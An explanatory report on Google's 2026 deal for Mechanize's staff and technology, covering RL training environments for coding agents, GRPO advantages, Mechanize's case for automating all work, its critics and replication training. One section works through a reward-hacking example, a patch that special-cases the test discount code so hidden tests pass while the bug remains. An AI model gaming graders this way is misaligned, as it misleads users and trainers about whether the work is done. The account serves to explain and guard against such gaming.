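# Google's 2026 deal for the staff and technology of Mechanize

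## What Mechanize makes and how it trains AI models

In September 2026 Google completed a deal for staff and technology from Mechanize, a San Francisco startup of about 35 people. Mechanize builds simulated software jobs that AI companies use to train and test coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct software over many steps with little human help. A month earlier, The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* cited a Business Insider report of talks on a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. The plan was for Google to hire some of the staff and take a non-exclusive licence, which lets the owner license the same technology to others. Google did not buy the company. Co-founder Tamay Besiroglu has been at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, since August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers reportedly moved with him, according to the Chinese technology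 site IT之家 in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026).

Mechanize says it builds reinforcement learning environments and sells them to the leading AI labs. It does not train models itself. The labs train their models on Mechanize's tasks, and the grades determine which attempts the training encourages.

### From web text to practice

A lab starts with a neural network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, are set to random values. In pretraining, the lab feeds the network a huge and varied body of text and adjusts the parameters to make it better at predicting what comes next. The resulting model has broad knowledge, including of code, but little practice at completing a job from start to finish. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes post-training, the last stage, as fitting the model to particular tasks and to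 interacting with people, often using orders of magnitude less data than pretraining.

Midtraining has no standard definition, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*. The paper uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than the former and longer than the latter. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of coding models, recognises only two main stages and includes a similar step, which it calls annealing, in pretraining. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats midtraining as a separate stage that improves chosen skills, such as maths and coding, while keeping the general ones.

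Two things usually change at this point, according to *ReMiT* (2026). The data shifts from general web text to a higher-quality mixture with more code, science and worked reasoning. The learning rate, which sets how far each batch of data moves the parameters, also drops quickly to almost zero, which helps the model retain what it has learned.

AI labs normally use reinforcement learning (RL) in post-training. Pretraining makes a model more likely to produce text like the text it is trained on. In RL, the model instead attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the lab adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at RL environment startups and AI labs for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, trace the current wave of RL training to OpenAI's o1, a model that learned from maths and coding problems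 with checkable answers. Labs have since widened the range of tasks used in RL and used far more computing power for it.

### A bug report, a repository and hidden tests

Mechanize compares one of its tasks to a take-home test for a coding agent. A training environment consists of instructions, a working computer setup and a grader, a program or model that supplies the reward by scoring the attempt. Usage varies, and some people in the industry use "environment" to mean only the computer setup. The distinction seldom matters for coding, because one setup commonly holds just one task.

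In a small job, for example, an agent might have to fix an online shop's software that takes a discount off twice when a customer enters the code SPRING10 and then reloads the checkout page. The instructions are the bug report, a few lines long. The setup is a copy of the shop's code repository (the source files and their history of changes) from before anyone fixed the fault, plus an operating system and the tools the agent needs to read files, edit them and run the program.

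The grader is a set of tests that the agent cannot see. One test enters SPRING10, reloads the page and compares the total with the correct one. It fails on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Other tests cover things that already worked, such as applying a discount without reloading the page. These should still pass, so an agent can't succeed by removing discounts from the shop.

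The agent explores the repository, edits the code and submits its edits as a patch. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) sets up software tasks in this form, with a repository, a description of the issue and a checker that a computer can run.

### Eight attempts, two passes

A single score of 1 carries little information, because the model might have done something clever or the task might have been trivial. Many training methods therefore have the model attempt the same task several times and compare the results. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used example. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the simplest version of this comparison, which subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward.

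Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the discount bug and two pass. The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Each passing attempt gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each failing attempt gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Researchers call this number the advantage. The training step makes the actions in the two passing attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and the actions in the six failing attempts less likely, with a weight of 0.25. (Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which here turns the figures into about +1.73 and −0.58. The ratio between them stays the same.)

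The same subtraction gives very different results as the number of passes changes:

| Passes out of 8 | Average reward | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none to penalise |

In the top and bottom rows, all eight attempts get the same score, either 0 because they all fail or 1 because they all pass. Each score then equals the average, so every attempt has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the task, although the lab has paid for eight full attempts. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) adds that this happens more often as training goes on, because the model increasingly passes every attempt at easy tasks while it still fails every attempt at hard ones. This problem is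 called advantage collapse, and papers on it include *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026).

How often a group is wasted depends on the pass rate. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G attempts is usable, meaning it contains at least one pass and one failure, as 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the chance that each attempt passes. This chance is highest when p = ½. With eight attempts, it is 99% at a pass rate of 50%, 90% at 25%, and 15% at 2%. Using 64 attempts raises the chance for the 2% task to about 73%, but takes eight times as much compute.

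Practitioners' rules of thumb fit this fairly well. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task the model never passes may also be impossible, and the builder can rule that out only by having a person solve it blind. One suggestion was to retire a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. The formula alone doesn't explain that, because at a 70% pass rate about 94% of groups of eight attempts still contain both successes and failures. Presumably the computing power is more useful on harder tasks.

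So a task's difficulty depends on the model attempting it, and a task becomes less useful for training as models improve. A lab that keeps training needs a steady supply of new tasks that are slightly too hard for its current model to do reliably.

### When one of the passes is a cheat

The calculation uses only the ones and zeros. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* points out that when every attempt in a group gets the same score, the group produces no signal, even if the attempts differ greatly in the quality of their debugging. Similarly, the calculation treats the two passes in the example the same, regardless of how well each one debugged.

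Suppose one of them repaired the faulty line. The other added a special case that reverses the extra discount if the code is SPRING10 and the customer has reloaded the page. Customers with any other code still get their discount twice. But the hidden tests use only SPRING10, the code in the bug report, so both patches pass, earning a reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.75 each. Training therefore reinforces the special case as strongly as the repair.

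This is reward hacking, earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. One more test, with a different discount code, would have caught the special case, which would then have received −0.125 like the other failures instead of a reward. The real repair, as the only pass in the group, would have received +0.875.

This problem is worse on harder tasks. If all seven honest attempts fail and only the special case passes, the special case gets +0.875 and each honest attempt gets −0.125. The method reinforces rare successes most strongly, which is sensible when they are real. But a grader that accepts false solutions therefore does the most damage on tasks the model can't yet do, which are the ones a lab most wants it to learn.

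Graders can also reject correct solutions. If a hidden test requires a detail that the bug report never mentioned, a correct patch fails and training discourages it. In *Introducing GBA Eval*, a post from Mechanize, Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu (2026) criticize public coding tests for both faults. They cite an OpenAI analysis of part of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of bug-fixing tasks, in which nearly 60% of the problems examined had tests that would reject correct solutions. They also describe tasks whose solutions are in the repository's history, where an agent can look them up.

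*RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) describes checkable rewards in maths and code as simple, reliable and less susceptible to reward hacking. A test suite is harder to fool than a model that judges answers by how good they look, but it can still have gaps that let wrong answers pass. The people who build and buy these tasks told Barber and Denain that resistance to reward hacking was their most important measure of quality, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. One founder said that checking whether a grader can be hacked takes "many many iterations".

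A task's commercial value depends on its difficulty and the quality of its grader. Mechanize estimates that a lab spends around $2,400 on computing power for each task during RL training, a figure that Barber and Denain cite. A task at the wrong difficulty wastes that money, and a bad grader is worse because the lab pays to make its model better at cheating. Mechanize had an interest in making cheap tasks look expensive to use, but the reasoning holds even if the true figure is much lower.

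### Benchmarks, training data and the head start of software

A benchmark, a fixed set of graded tasks for comparing models, has the same parts as a training environment, and Yang and colleagues treat the two as essentially interchangeable. The difference is that RL uses the score to change the model, whereas benchmarking only records it. A task that no current model can pass is therefore a good benchmark item, since it leaves room to measure later models, but it is useless for the kind of training in the example. A lab also can't trust a benchmark result on tasks it used for training, because the model may have learned the answers. Training is a much bigger business than benchmarking, and an employee of one environment startup estimated that it gets perhaps 10 to 20 times as many requests.

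Labs also use environments to produce text for midtraining, which may help explain what Google wanted from the deal. They have a model attempt the tasks, keep the records of successful attempts, and train a model on those records. One successful attempt at a task is enough, whereas RL needs several attempts with differing results. Grading still matters, because an attempt that cheats and passes can end up in the training text. A founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the leaders tend to prefer this method because large-scale RL is hard to set up. IT之家 reports that the staff who moved from Mechanize to Google work mainly on midtraining.

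AI models could in principle be trained this way for almost any office job. Software was among the first areas, along with maths, because a computer can run code and check what it does without a human marker. The Next Web gives this as the reason Mechanize, whose stated aim is to automate every job, began with programming. Coding tasks are also relatively cheap to set up because the repository already exists, whereas an environment for booking holiday flats requires somebody to build a convincing copy of the booking site. There was also already a large market for the result.

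Tests cover only part of what a software engineer does, though. As one researcher pointed out to Barber and Denain, many different patches can pass the same tests, and some reflect better design decisions than others. A clean fix for the discount bug and one that is hard to maintain would both earn a 1 if they passed. *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, May 2025) said that models already outdid most engineers on narrow coding tasks but needed very close supervision in practice. Mechanize's job advertisement *Junior Software Engineer* says the remaining failures are in the complex parts of the work that call for judgement. Those parts are also the hardest to write graders for, and Mechanize focused its business on them.

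## Mechanize's founding and its case for automating all work (April 2025)

Before they sold coding tasks, Mechanize's founders, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, studied how the economy would change if AI could do everyone's job. All three worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that Besiroglu co-founded in 2022. Epoch studies trends in AI, builds benchmarks and models the effects of automation on growth, jobs and wages. Many people in the field trusted it to check AI companies' claims about their models impartially.

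Besiroglu announced Mechanize on X on 17 April 2025, with the goal of "the full automation of all work". The Fortune article *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that Barnett had already left Epoch and that the other two founders planned to stay for about another month. The company would start with office work, since manual jobs would also need robots.

In the founding statement on the company's website, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) list their backers as the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, Stripe's co-founder Patrick Collison, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, and Marcus Abramovitch. Press reports also named Jeff Dean, then Google's chief AI scientist, as an early backer, but he is not on the list. Another funding round followed in April 2026.

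The original statement did list Dean as an investor, as reported. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post about the launch, *You Better Mechanize*, reproduces it with Dean's name between Patel's and Douglas's. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025), which summarises a New York Times report, also named Dean that June. The later version of the statement is otherwise the same, so somebody at Mechanize apparently removed his name. Mechanize's homepage had also dropped it by May 2026. Dean may have given up his stake, or he or Mechanize may have stopped wanting to advertise it. He has since left Google. The original statement lists him among individual investors, so it is not evidence that Google itself held a stake.

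### Adding up the world's wages

Barnett and colleagues measured their market by total wages, which are around $18 trillion a year in the US and $60 trillion worldwide. An AI that could do any job could in principle compete for all of that money.

That overstates what anyone selling AI could collect. If several companies offered an AI accountant that cost them $5,000 a year to run, competition would push the price towards $5,000, whatever human accountants used to earn, and employers or their customers would keep the difference. Mechanize would get an even smaller share, because it sells practice tasks to AI labs rather than labour to employers. But even 1% of $60 trillion is $600 billion a year, so a lab that believes the argument has good reason to pay for anything that brings automation closer.

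The founders bet that most of this value would come from ordinary jobs rather than from "geniuses in a data center". The phrase alludes to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has described future AI as a country of geniuses working on hard problems. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published on Epoch AI's website, Erdil and Barnett argued against the views of Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who both expect much of AI's benefit to come through research.

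In its summary of the essay, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* reports an estimate that research and development had contributed only about 20% of growth in labour productivity. Erdil and Barnett also thought researchers' jobs were harder to automate than they look, because most of the work isn't pure reasoning. Researchers have to pursue projects on their own initiative, work with more than text and keep track of a lot of context. An AI that could do all of that could also do most other jobs, which together account for far more money than research does.

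In its founding statement, Mechanize gave much the same weaknesses as the reason AI could not yet take most jobs: models were unreliable, handled long contexts badly and went off course in long-term plans. The company intended to correct these faults by training models on simulated work.

AI can matter before it can do a whole job, though. Mowshowitz gives the example of a job that is 90% automated, so that one person can do what remains of ten people's work and the other nine lose their jobs. The same could happen in a research laboratory well before AI can fully replace a researcher. The 20% figure also describes research by a limited supply of humans, and much cheaper research might contribute more.

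### What changes when money can buy workers

The founders' growth argument goes back to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which defines explosive growth as a year in which world output rises more than 30% above its previous peak. An economy growing 30% a year doubles in about 2.6 years, compared with about 23 years at 3%, roughly the recent average.

An economy can reinvest its output in more machines but not in more people. A factory owner who keeps adding machines without adding workers ends up with idle machines. If AI can do the workers' jobs, the owner can buy more labour too, and this limit disappears.

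Erdil and Besiroglu write output as Y = AKᵝ, where K is capital, which now includes AI workers, and A is productivity, which research raises. New ideas get harder to find, and the estimate they use for the US implies that doubling research effort eventually multiplies productivity by 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Suppose that doubling capital doubles output at constant productivity (β = 1). Doubling both capital and research effort then eventually multiplies output by 2 × 1.25, or 2.5. The economy has more than twice as much to reinvest, so growth speeds up. This holds for any β above 0.68, because β + 0.32 is then greater than 1.

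They get explosive growth even without research, provided AI workers are cheap enough. In this version the economy saves a share s of its output and spends the savings on AI workers and other capital. Growth passes 30% a year if an AI worker costs no more than s^(10/7) × $150,000:

| Share of output saved | Highest cost per AI worker for 30% growth |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | $5,600 |
| 20% | $15,000 |
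| 30% | $27,000 |
| 40% | $41,000 |

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the actual cost by pricing the hardware needed to match the human brain, which by one estimate performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. They arrive at about $15,000, so a savings rate of 20% would be enough, and Western countries have often saved that much.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computing power, it would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. The calculation conservatively assumes that hardware prices stay the same, though cheaper hardware would help. It also assumes software as efficient as the brain, and developing that software is the difficult part.

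Erdil and Besiroglu add that automating many tasks within a short period could cause output to surge, perhaps temporarily. They then consider nine counterarguments, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and customers who prefer goods made by people. They find none decisive and complain that many lack numbers. Regulation could prevent explosive growth, they think, but would probably need lasting cooperation between countries. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even" and warn against high confidence in that estimate.

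Two years later, the founding statement described explosive growth as the likely result of completely automating labour. The two positions are compatible, because the even odds also account for the possibility that widespread automation never comes. But the announcement omitted the doubts that took up much of the 2023 review.

### GATE, the model behind the optimism

In March 2025, less than four weeks before Mechanize's launch, Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (*GATE*, 2025), a computer model of an economy that automates itself. According to Epoch AI's documentation, Erdil started the project and built the prototype, Besiroglu coordinated it, and Barnett helped with the writing and parameter settings.

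In GATE, investment buys chips and research, which increase "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy. AI workers, people and other capital then produce output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest at each point to maximize the value of a typical household's consumption over time.

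The model's assumptions favor automation. It assumes that every task can be automated with enough computing power and innovation. Epoch acknowledges in *GATE: Modeling the trajectory of AI and automation* (2025) that the model lets software fully replace people even in work that would need a robot. It also assumes that workers who lose their tasks either all move smoothly to the remaining ones or all leave the workforce.

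GATE does include an important brake. If AI makes software almost free but people still have to do the plumbing, the plumbing limits how much the whole economy can grow. Economists call this a Baumol effect. A parameter, ρ, sets its strength, with a default of −0.65. The standard formula for this kind of bottleneck gives a feel for what that number means. Imagine that AI did its share of the tasks for free and in unlimited quantities. Total labour input would still have a ceiling:

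| Share of tasks AI does | Ceiling if workers move to the remaining tasks | Ceiling if they leave the workforce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 2.5 times today's level | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 34 times |

So the brake is fairly weak. Automating less than a third of tasks could more than double labour input, and doing that within a few years would mean very fast growth. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that in GATE's default simulations, growth can pass 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of them. With optional settings for cautious investors, research benefits that spill over to competitors, and workers who can't change tasks, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks.

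Some of the other outputs are hard to believe. The planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about fifty times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. World growth reaches 23% in 2027, a figure that astonished the hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model. Potlogea and Ho call that growth rate extremely unlikely. They can't fully explain why real investment is so much lower than in the model, and they accept that investors may see something the model lacks. Epoch warns users in its documentation not to treat the outputs as its forecasts.

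GATE therefore supports the claim that if computing power can provide a substitute for human labour, growth could speed up a lot well before full automation. It's much weaker evidence that this will happen soon. The model also leaves out training data, which is close to what Mechanize sells, and *GATE* concedes that a shortage of data could delay automation. If the founders were right that their tasks were badly needed, the model's dates were probably too early.

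### The claim that the future is already written

The growth argument gives a reason to want automation, but the founders could still have chosen not to speed it up. Six months after the launch, they addressed this in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), arguing that humanity has very little choice about which technologies it develops.

They point out that inventions tend to appear soon after becoming possible, often in several places at once. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies without contact also develop similar technologies and institutions. When the Spanish reached the Aztecs, both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and cities on rectangular grids.

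Barnett and colleagues argue that countries can give up a technology only if something else does nearly the same job. Nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas were available. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. They accept human cloning as a counterexample but argue that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence against their view.

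The founders argue that replacing workers with AI would quickly bring a large advantage. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, but a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. A country that refused such machines would fall far behind, so they conclude that the only real choice is to speed up full automation or wait for others to do it.

The Aztec and telephone examples support a narrower claim. Bell and Gray's race shows that neither man was indispensable, but not whether the telephone could have come ten years later or under different rules. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology, and delay is the goal for people who want time to prepare. If someone else would have automated all work anyway, Mechanize would only make it happen earlier, and its founders need to show that earlier is better.

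The founders spend much less of the essay on the benefits, mentioning cures that could lengthen billions of lives, material abundance and relief from chronic pain. Keller, who describes himself as a technological determinist, complains in *Water Above the Ocean* that this part amounts to a paragraph and a half of possibilities without evidence. The Cosmos Institute calls the founders' outlook "technocalvinism" and replies that people have steered technology before. It wants a competitive alternative that keeps humans involved, which it compares to renewable energy. Kulveit argues in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that humanity could become better at acting together, a possibility the founders leave out.

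### How long the founders thought it would take

The founders wanted to automate the economy as soon as possible, but they expected it to take a long time. Barnett thought AI would need 10 to 20 years to handle any job done at a computer, while Besiroglu and Erdil said 20 to 30, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work. He contrasted this with Amodei's view that AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything within two or three years.

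Erdil and Barnett had already argued on an Epoch podcast about when AI would transform the economy. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expected this to take 30 to 35 years or more, and Barnett 10 to 15. They disagreed about how hard it would be to give AI agency, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps in a changing situation.

Besiroglu and Erdil explained their caution in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an episode of Patel's podcast. Patel disclosed that he had invested in their company. They said the computing power used to train AI had grown by about ten orders of magnitude in ten years, and perhaps three more remained before growth had to slow down. If new abilities depend on more computing power, they would then arrive less often. Mowshowitz objected that better algorithms and new training methods were also producing new abilities. This objection is difficult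 for the founders because their company sells material for a new training method.

Patel's summary of their view was that the economy would double every year or two once automation arrived, which means growth of 41% to 100% a year.

### Wages and bargaining power

Workers can bargain because they can refuse to work. If an AI could do the same job, an employer would have no reason to pay a person more than the AI costs, and a strike would not threaten the employer. Anyone who lives on wages would then depend on the owners of AI, or on governments that no longer needed their labour or their income tax. Kulveit, as Mowshowitz quotes him, called it unwise to pursue full automation without an answer to "gradual disempowerment", the step-by-step loss of human influence over an economy and state that can run without people. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and AI safety campaigner, admired the founders'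 work at Epoch but expected automation to be a huge loss for most humans.

Besiroglu told TechCrunch that wages could rise, because people would be more valuable in complementary roles that AI couldn't fill. Dyos quotes his reply that even if wages fell, people also receive rents, dividends and government welfare. According to Mowshowitz, Erdil went further on Patel's podcast, saying he expected wages to rise at first but eventually fall, by which time people could live on the capital they owned. Barnett told the New York Times that the benefits of a much richer society would outweigh the harm of lost jobs.

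The point about complementary roles works for partial automation, but Mechanize's stated goal is to automate everything, which would leave no roles that AI can't fill. People would then depend on income from property and the state. Dividends don't help people who own no shares, and people without bargaining power have less influence over how generous welfare is. The founders supported ideas such as a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but The Decoder found no concrete plan for the transition. Slashdot's summary of the TechCrunch article raises the same worry, that wealth would collect around whoever owned the agents.

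GATE can't settle this, because it has no wages or prices and only one representative household. A simulation in which average consumption soars could mean that most people get richer or that a few get nearly everything.

The founders were open about wanting to automate all work. *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025), The Star's reprint of the New York Times report, contrasts them with executives who used to insist that they were only "augmenting" workers.

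### Speeding up before the safety work is done

Other critics worried more about controlling AI than about jobs. Researchers don't yet have a dependable way to make very capable AI systems do what people intend, and Mechanize planned to make those systems more capable. Holly Elmore, the head of the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of advanced AI, was more sympathetic. He hoped for specialised AI that automates particular tasks, which he considered safer than a race towards general superintelligence. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that Mechanize's product was one of the least specialised he had ever heard a company pitch. Mechanize wanted AI to finish long tasks without clear criteria, coordinate with others and recover from setbacks. Ngo expected such autonomy to be the slowest part of general intelligence to arrive.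 If he was right, the lack of this autonomy was holding back the most dangerous systems, and Mechanize was working to develop it.

Erdil replied on Patel's podcast that he saw no evidence that AI systems become misaligned (pursue goals people didn't intend) once they are intelligent enough. He and Besiroglu expected AIs to acquire a growing share of the world's resources, but mostly through trade, and thought AIs would gain little by seizing the rest. Both men were unsure whether faster progress made a good outcome more or less likely. They also gave extra weight to people alive today, some of whom will die before AI's benefits reach them if progress is slow.

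Mowshowitz found the part about trade baffling. He asked why AIs that already controlled nearly everything would leave the rest to humans, or maintain the public goods that humans need to survive. The founders' answer works only if AIs keep respecting human property after people can no longer defend it.

Much of the dispute is about when superintelligence will arrive. If it is decades away, automating office work mainly brings useful services sooner, but if it is close, automating that work also leaves less time to make superintelligence safe. According to Mowshowitz, Besiroglu accepted that human-level AI in 2027 would make a runaway acceleration quite likely. The founders' reassurance therefore relies partly on progress towards autonomous AI being slow, though their company's business is to speed it up.

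### Epoch's neutrality and the FrontierMath dispute

An institute that measures AI models learns where they fail, and a company that wants to sell training tasks needs the same knowledge. Ngo found it jarring that people who had built evaluations as a public good were now using that work to accelerate AI. Dyos quotes an X user who took the launch as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding into the development of frontier models. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded work on AI risk, had provided some of the money for that research. Erdil and Besiroglu thank it for supporting their 2023 review.

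Epoch had faced questions about its independence four months earlier. In December 2024 it revealed that OpenAI had supported the creation of FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI used the benchmark to present its new o3 model, and social media users felt that Epoch should have been more open about the relationship, as TechCrunch recalled in *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025). A company can fund a fair test of its own product, but outsiders need to know about the funding to judge the score. When Mechanize appeared, an Epoch director joked on X about getting "a comms crisis" for his birthday.

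Besiroglu denied that he and his co-founders had belonged to the AI safety community. Tao Lin, who had talked with all three over several years, agreed that they had discussed safety in good faith but had never opposed faster progress. Oliver Habryka disagreed and quoted a colleague of theirs at Epoch who took AI risks seriously. Ngo accepted that the founders were a less typical example than he had first thought, but still believed they had benefited from the community.

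This is a decent defence against a charge of betrayal, but it doesn't address the conflict of interest. People can hold the same opinions throughout and still build a business on research that readers thought was disinterested. In the founders' favour, they had published their growth arguments under their own names, along with the main objections, and the critics complained more about trust than about any particular false result.

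### The forecasts in 2026

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, an April and May survey on when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. These dates are close to Erdil's median of about 2045 and later than Barnett's range of 2035 to 2045. But the survey used a higher threshold than the founders did, and agreement between forecasters is only weak evidence that they're right.

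Job losses are a more direct but crude test. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 0.13% of the US labour force of 165 million that Erdil and Besiroglu used in their growth calculation. Companies may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, and the count misses jobs that employers decided not to fill. The small number is consistent with the founders' slow timetable, but also with much faster automation that had only just begun.

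Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power under construction could support more AI agents than the US has workers. A week later, its researchers judged that AI could not yet automate AI research and development. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equations, each AI worker does as much as a person, so the number of agents is a poor guide to economic growth until an agent can do a person's whole job.

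## How Mechanize builds and grades coding tasks (2025 to May 2026)

Mechanize keeps its work for AI labs confidential, but it has published two essays on how to make training tasks and one complete example. In the essays, from summer 2025, the founders predicted that labs would need thousands of varied environments and would pay thousands of dollars for a single task. The example is GBA Eval, a benchmark from May 2026 in which a coding agent writes software that imitates a handheld games console.

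### Ten thousand years of practice

Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, developers usually trained a pretrained language model further for each job, such as translation. GPT-3 had learned from so much varied text that it could often do a new job after seeing a few examples in its instructions. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predicted a similar change in RL in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. Labs were training models on small sets of specialised tasks, and the resulting skills broke down quickly on anything else. The founders expected labs to move to thousands of different environments, which would let the models adapt quickly to new tasks.

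They gave GPT-3 as the precedent but said little about the mechanism. Presumably a model that trains on one kind of task can score well by learning its quirks. Quirks differ between environments, so training across thousands of environments would mostly reinforce habits that help in all of them, such as rereading the instructions or testing the result.

The founders also estimated how much practice this would take. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 learned from about 600,000 maths problems in RL. At five minutes each, a person working around the clock would need about six years to do them all. The RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and matching the largest pretraining budgets would take about a thousand times as many. If the tasks grew in proportion, labs would need about 6,000 years' worth, and Barnett and colleagues put the order of magnitude at 10,000. They compare this with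 the human effort behind Windows Server 2008 or the video game GTA V. In working years of 2,000 hours, however, the 6,000 years become about 26,000, a few times the effort behind either product.

The total also depends on how many times the model attempts each task. Doubling the attempts would halve the number of tasks a lab could use with the same computing power, and the founders had little data on whether labs would move toward more or fewer attempts per task.

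Even with equal computing power, RL gives a model much less information to learn from than pretraining does. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* says that pretraining provides a token's worth of information for every token (a word or piece of a word), whereas a model in RL may write thousands or millions of tokens before it gets any feedback. A pass or fail carries at most one bit. That bit may be unusually valuable because it shows whether the model did the job, but GPT-3's success is a poor guide to how much a model would gain from 10,000 years of such practice.

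### Rebuilding software that already works

Unlike the text used for pretraining, 10,000 years' worth of RL tasks did not already exist. The founders proposed to create them from existing software, using a method they call replication training. A model receives a detailed specification and has to write a program that behaves exactly like an existing program or one of its features. The grader checks the copy's behaviour against the original's.

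They suggested starting with simple command-line tools (programs people run by typing instructions) that carry out obscure hashing or encryption algorithms. A hashing tool turns any file into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. To grade a copy, the builder could run the original on 1,000 files, record the fingerprints and check that the copy produces the same ones. Nobody has to work out the right answers, and another 1,000 tests take almost no extra work. In the discount example, the cheating patch passed because the tests used only SPRING10. Writing a special case to pass is much harder when the grader uses thousands of unseen inputs.

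This kind of work also exercises skills that models lacked. An agent copying a 10,000-line encryption program fails if the copy only looks right. It has to follow long instructions precisely, notice its own mistakes and keep going on a job that might take a person a month.

The founders named two weaknesses of replication training: good tests still take a lot of engineering, and software engineers seldom copy a program exactly, except when they move it to another system or replace an old one. They also doubted that this training would be enough to automate all work, because a model could become an excellent coder without learning to manage a project or plan outside software.

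Other researchers have since built tasks on the same pattern. *MindForge* (2026) describes 562 training environments in which an agent gets a working program and its public documentation, but not its source code. The founders expected the method to extend to websites, and in *ProgramDistill*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild web apps by exploring a finished version. In the hardest setting, where agents had to rebuild the full app, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 49.2% of workflows and Claude Opus 5 on 28.8%.

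*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard, was the largest public test of the idea. It uses 200 open-source programs, from small tools to the video software FFmpeg, with the source code removed. An agent can run the original program any number of times but must write its own version. Another agent had already run the original on many inputs and turned the results into hidden tests, with a median of 770 per program.

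In May 2026, none of the nine models tested passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. By 12 October, according to Vals AI's *ProgramBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had passed every test on 37 of the 200 programs and at least 95% of the tests on 130. Models have evidently become much better at replicating programs, though these scores don't show whether labs trained them to do it.

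Because the originals are public, a model might have memorised their code in pretraining. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, tested this on software that agents had to get working again. When they disguised the names in the code, the line similarity between the agents' solutions and the original fell from 0.51–0.96 to 0.03–0.44, but no model's pass rate dropped. Yang, Lieret and colleagues made models write in a different programming language from the original. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, while all three GPT models improved. Memorisation may help some models, but it doesn't explain most of their success.

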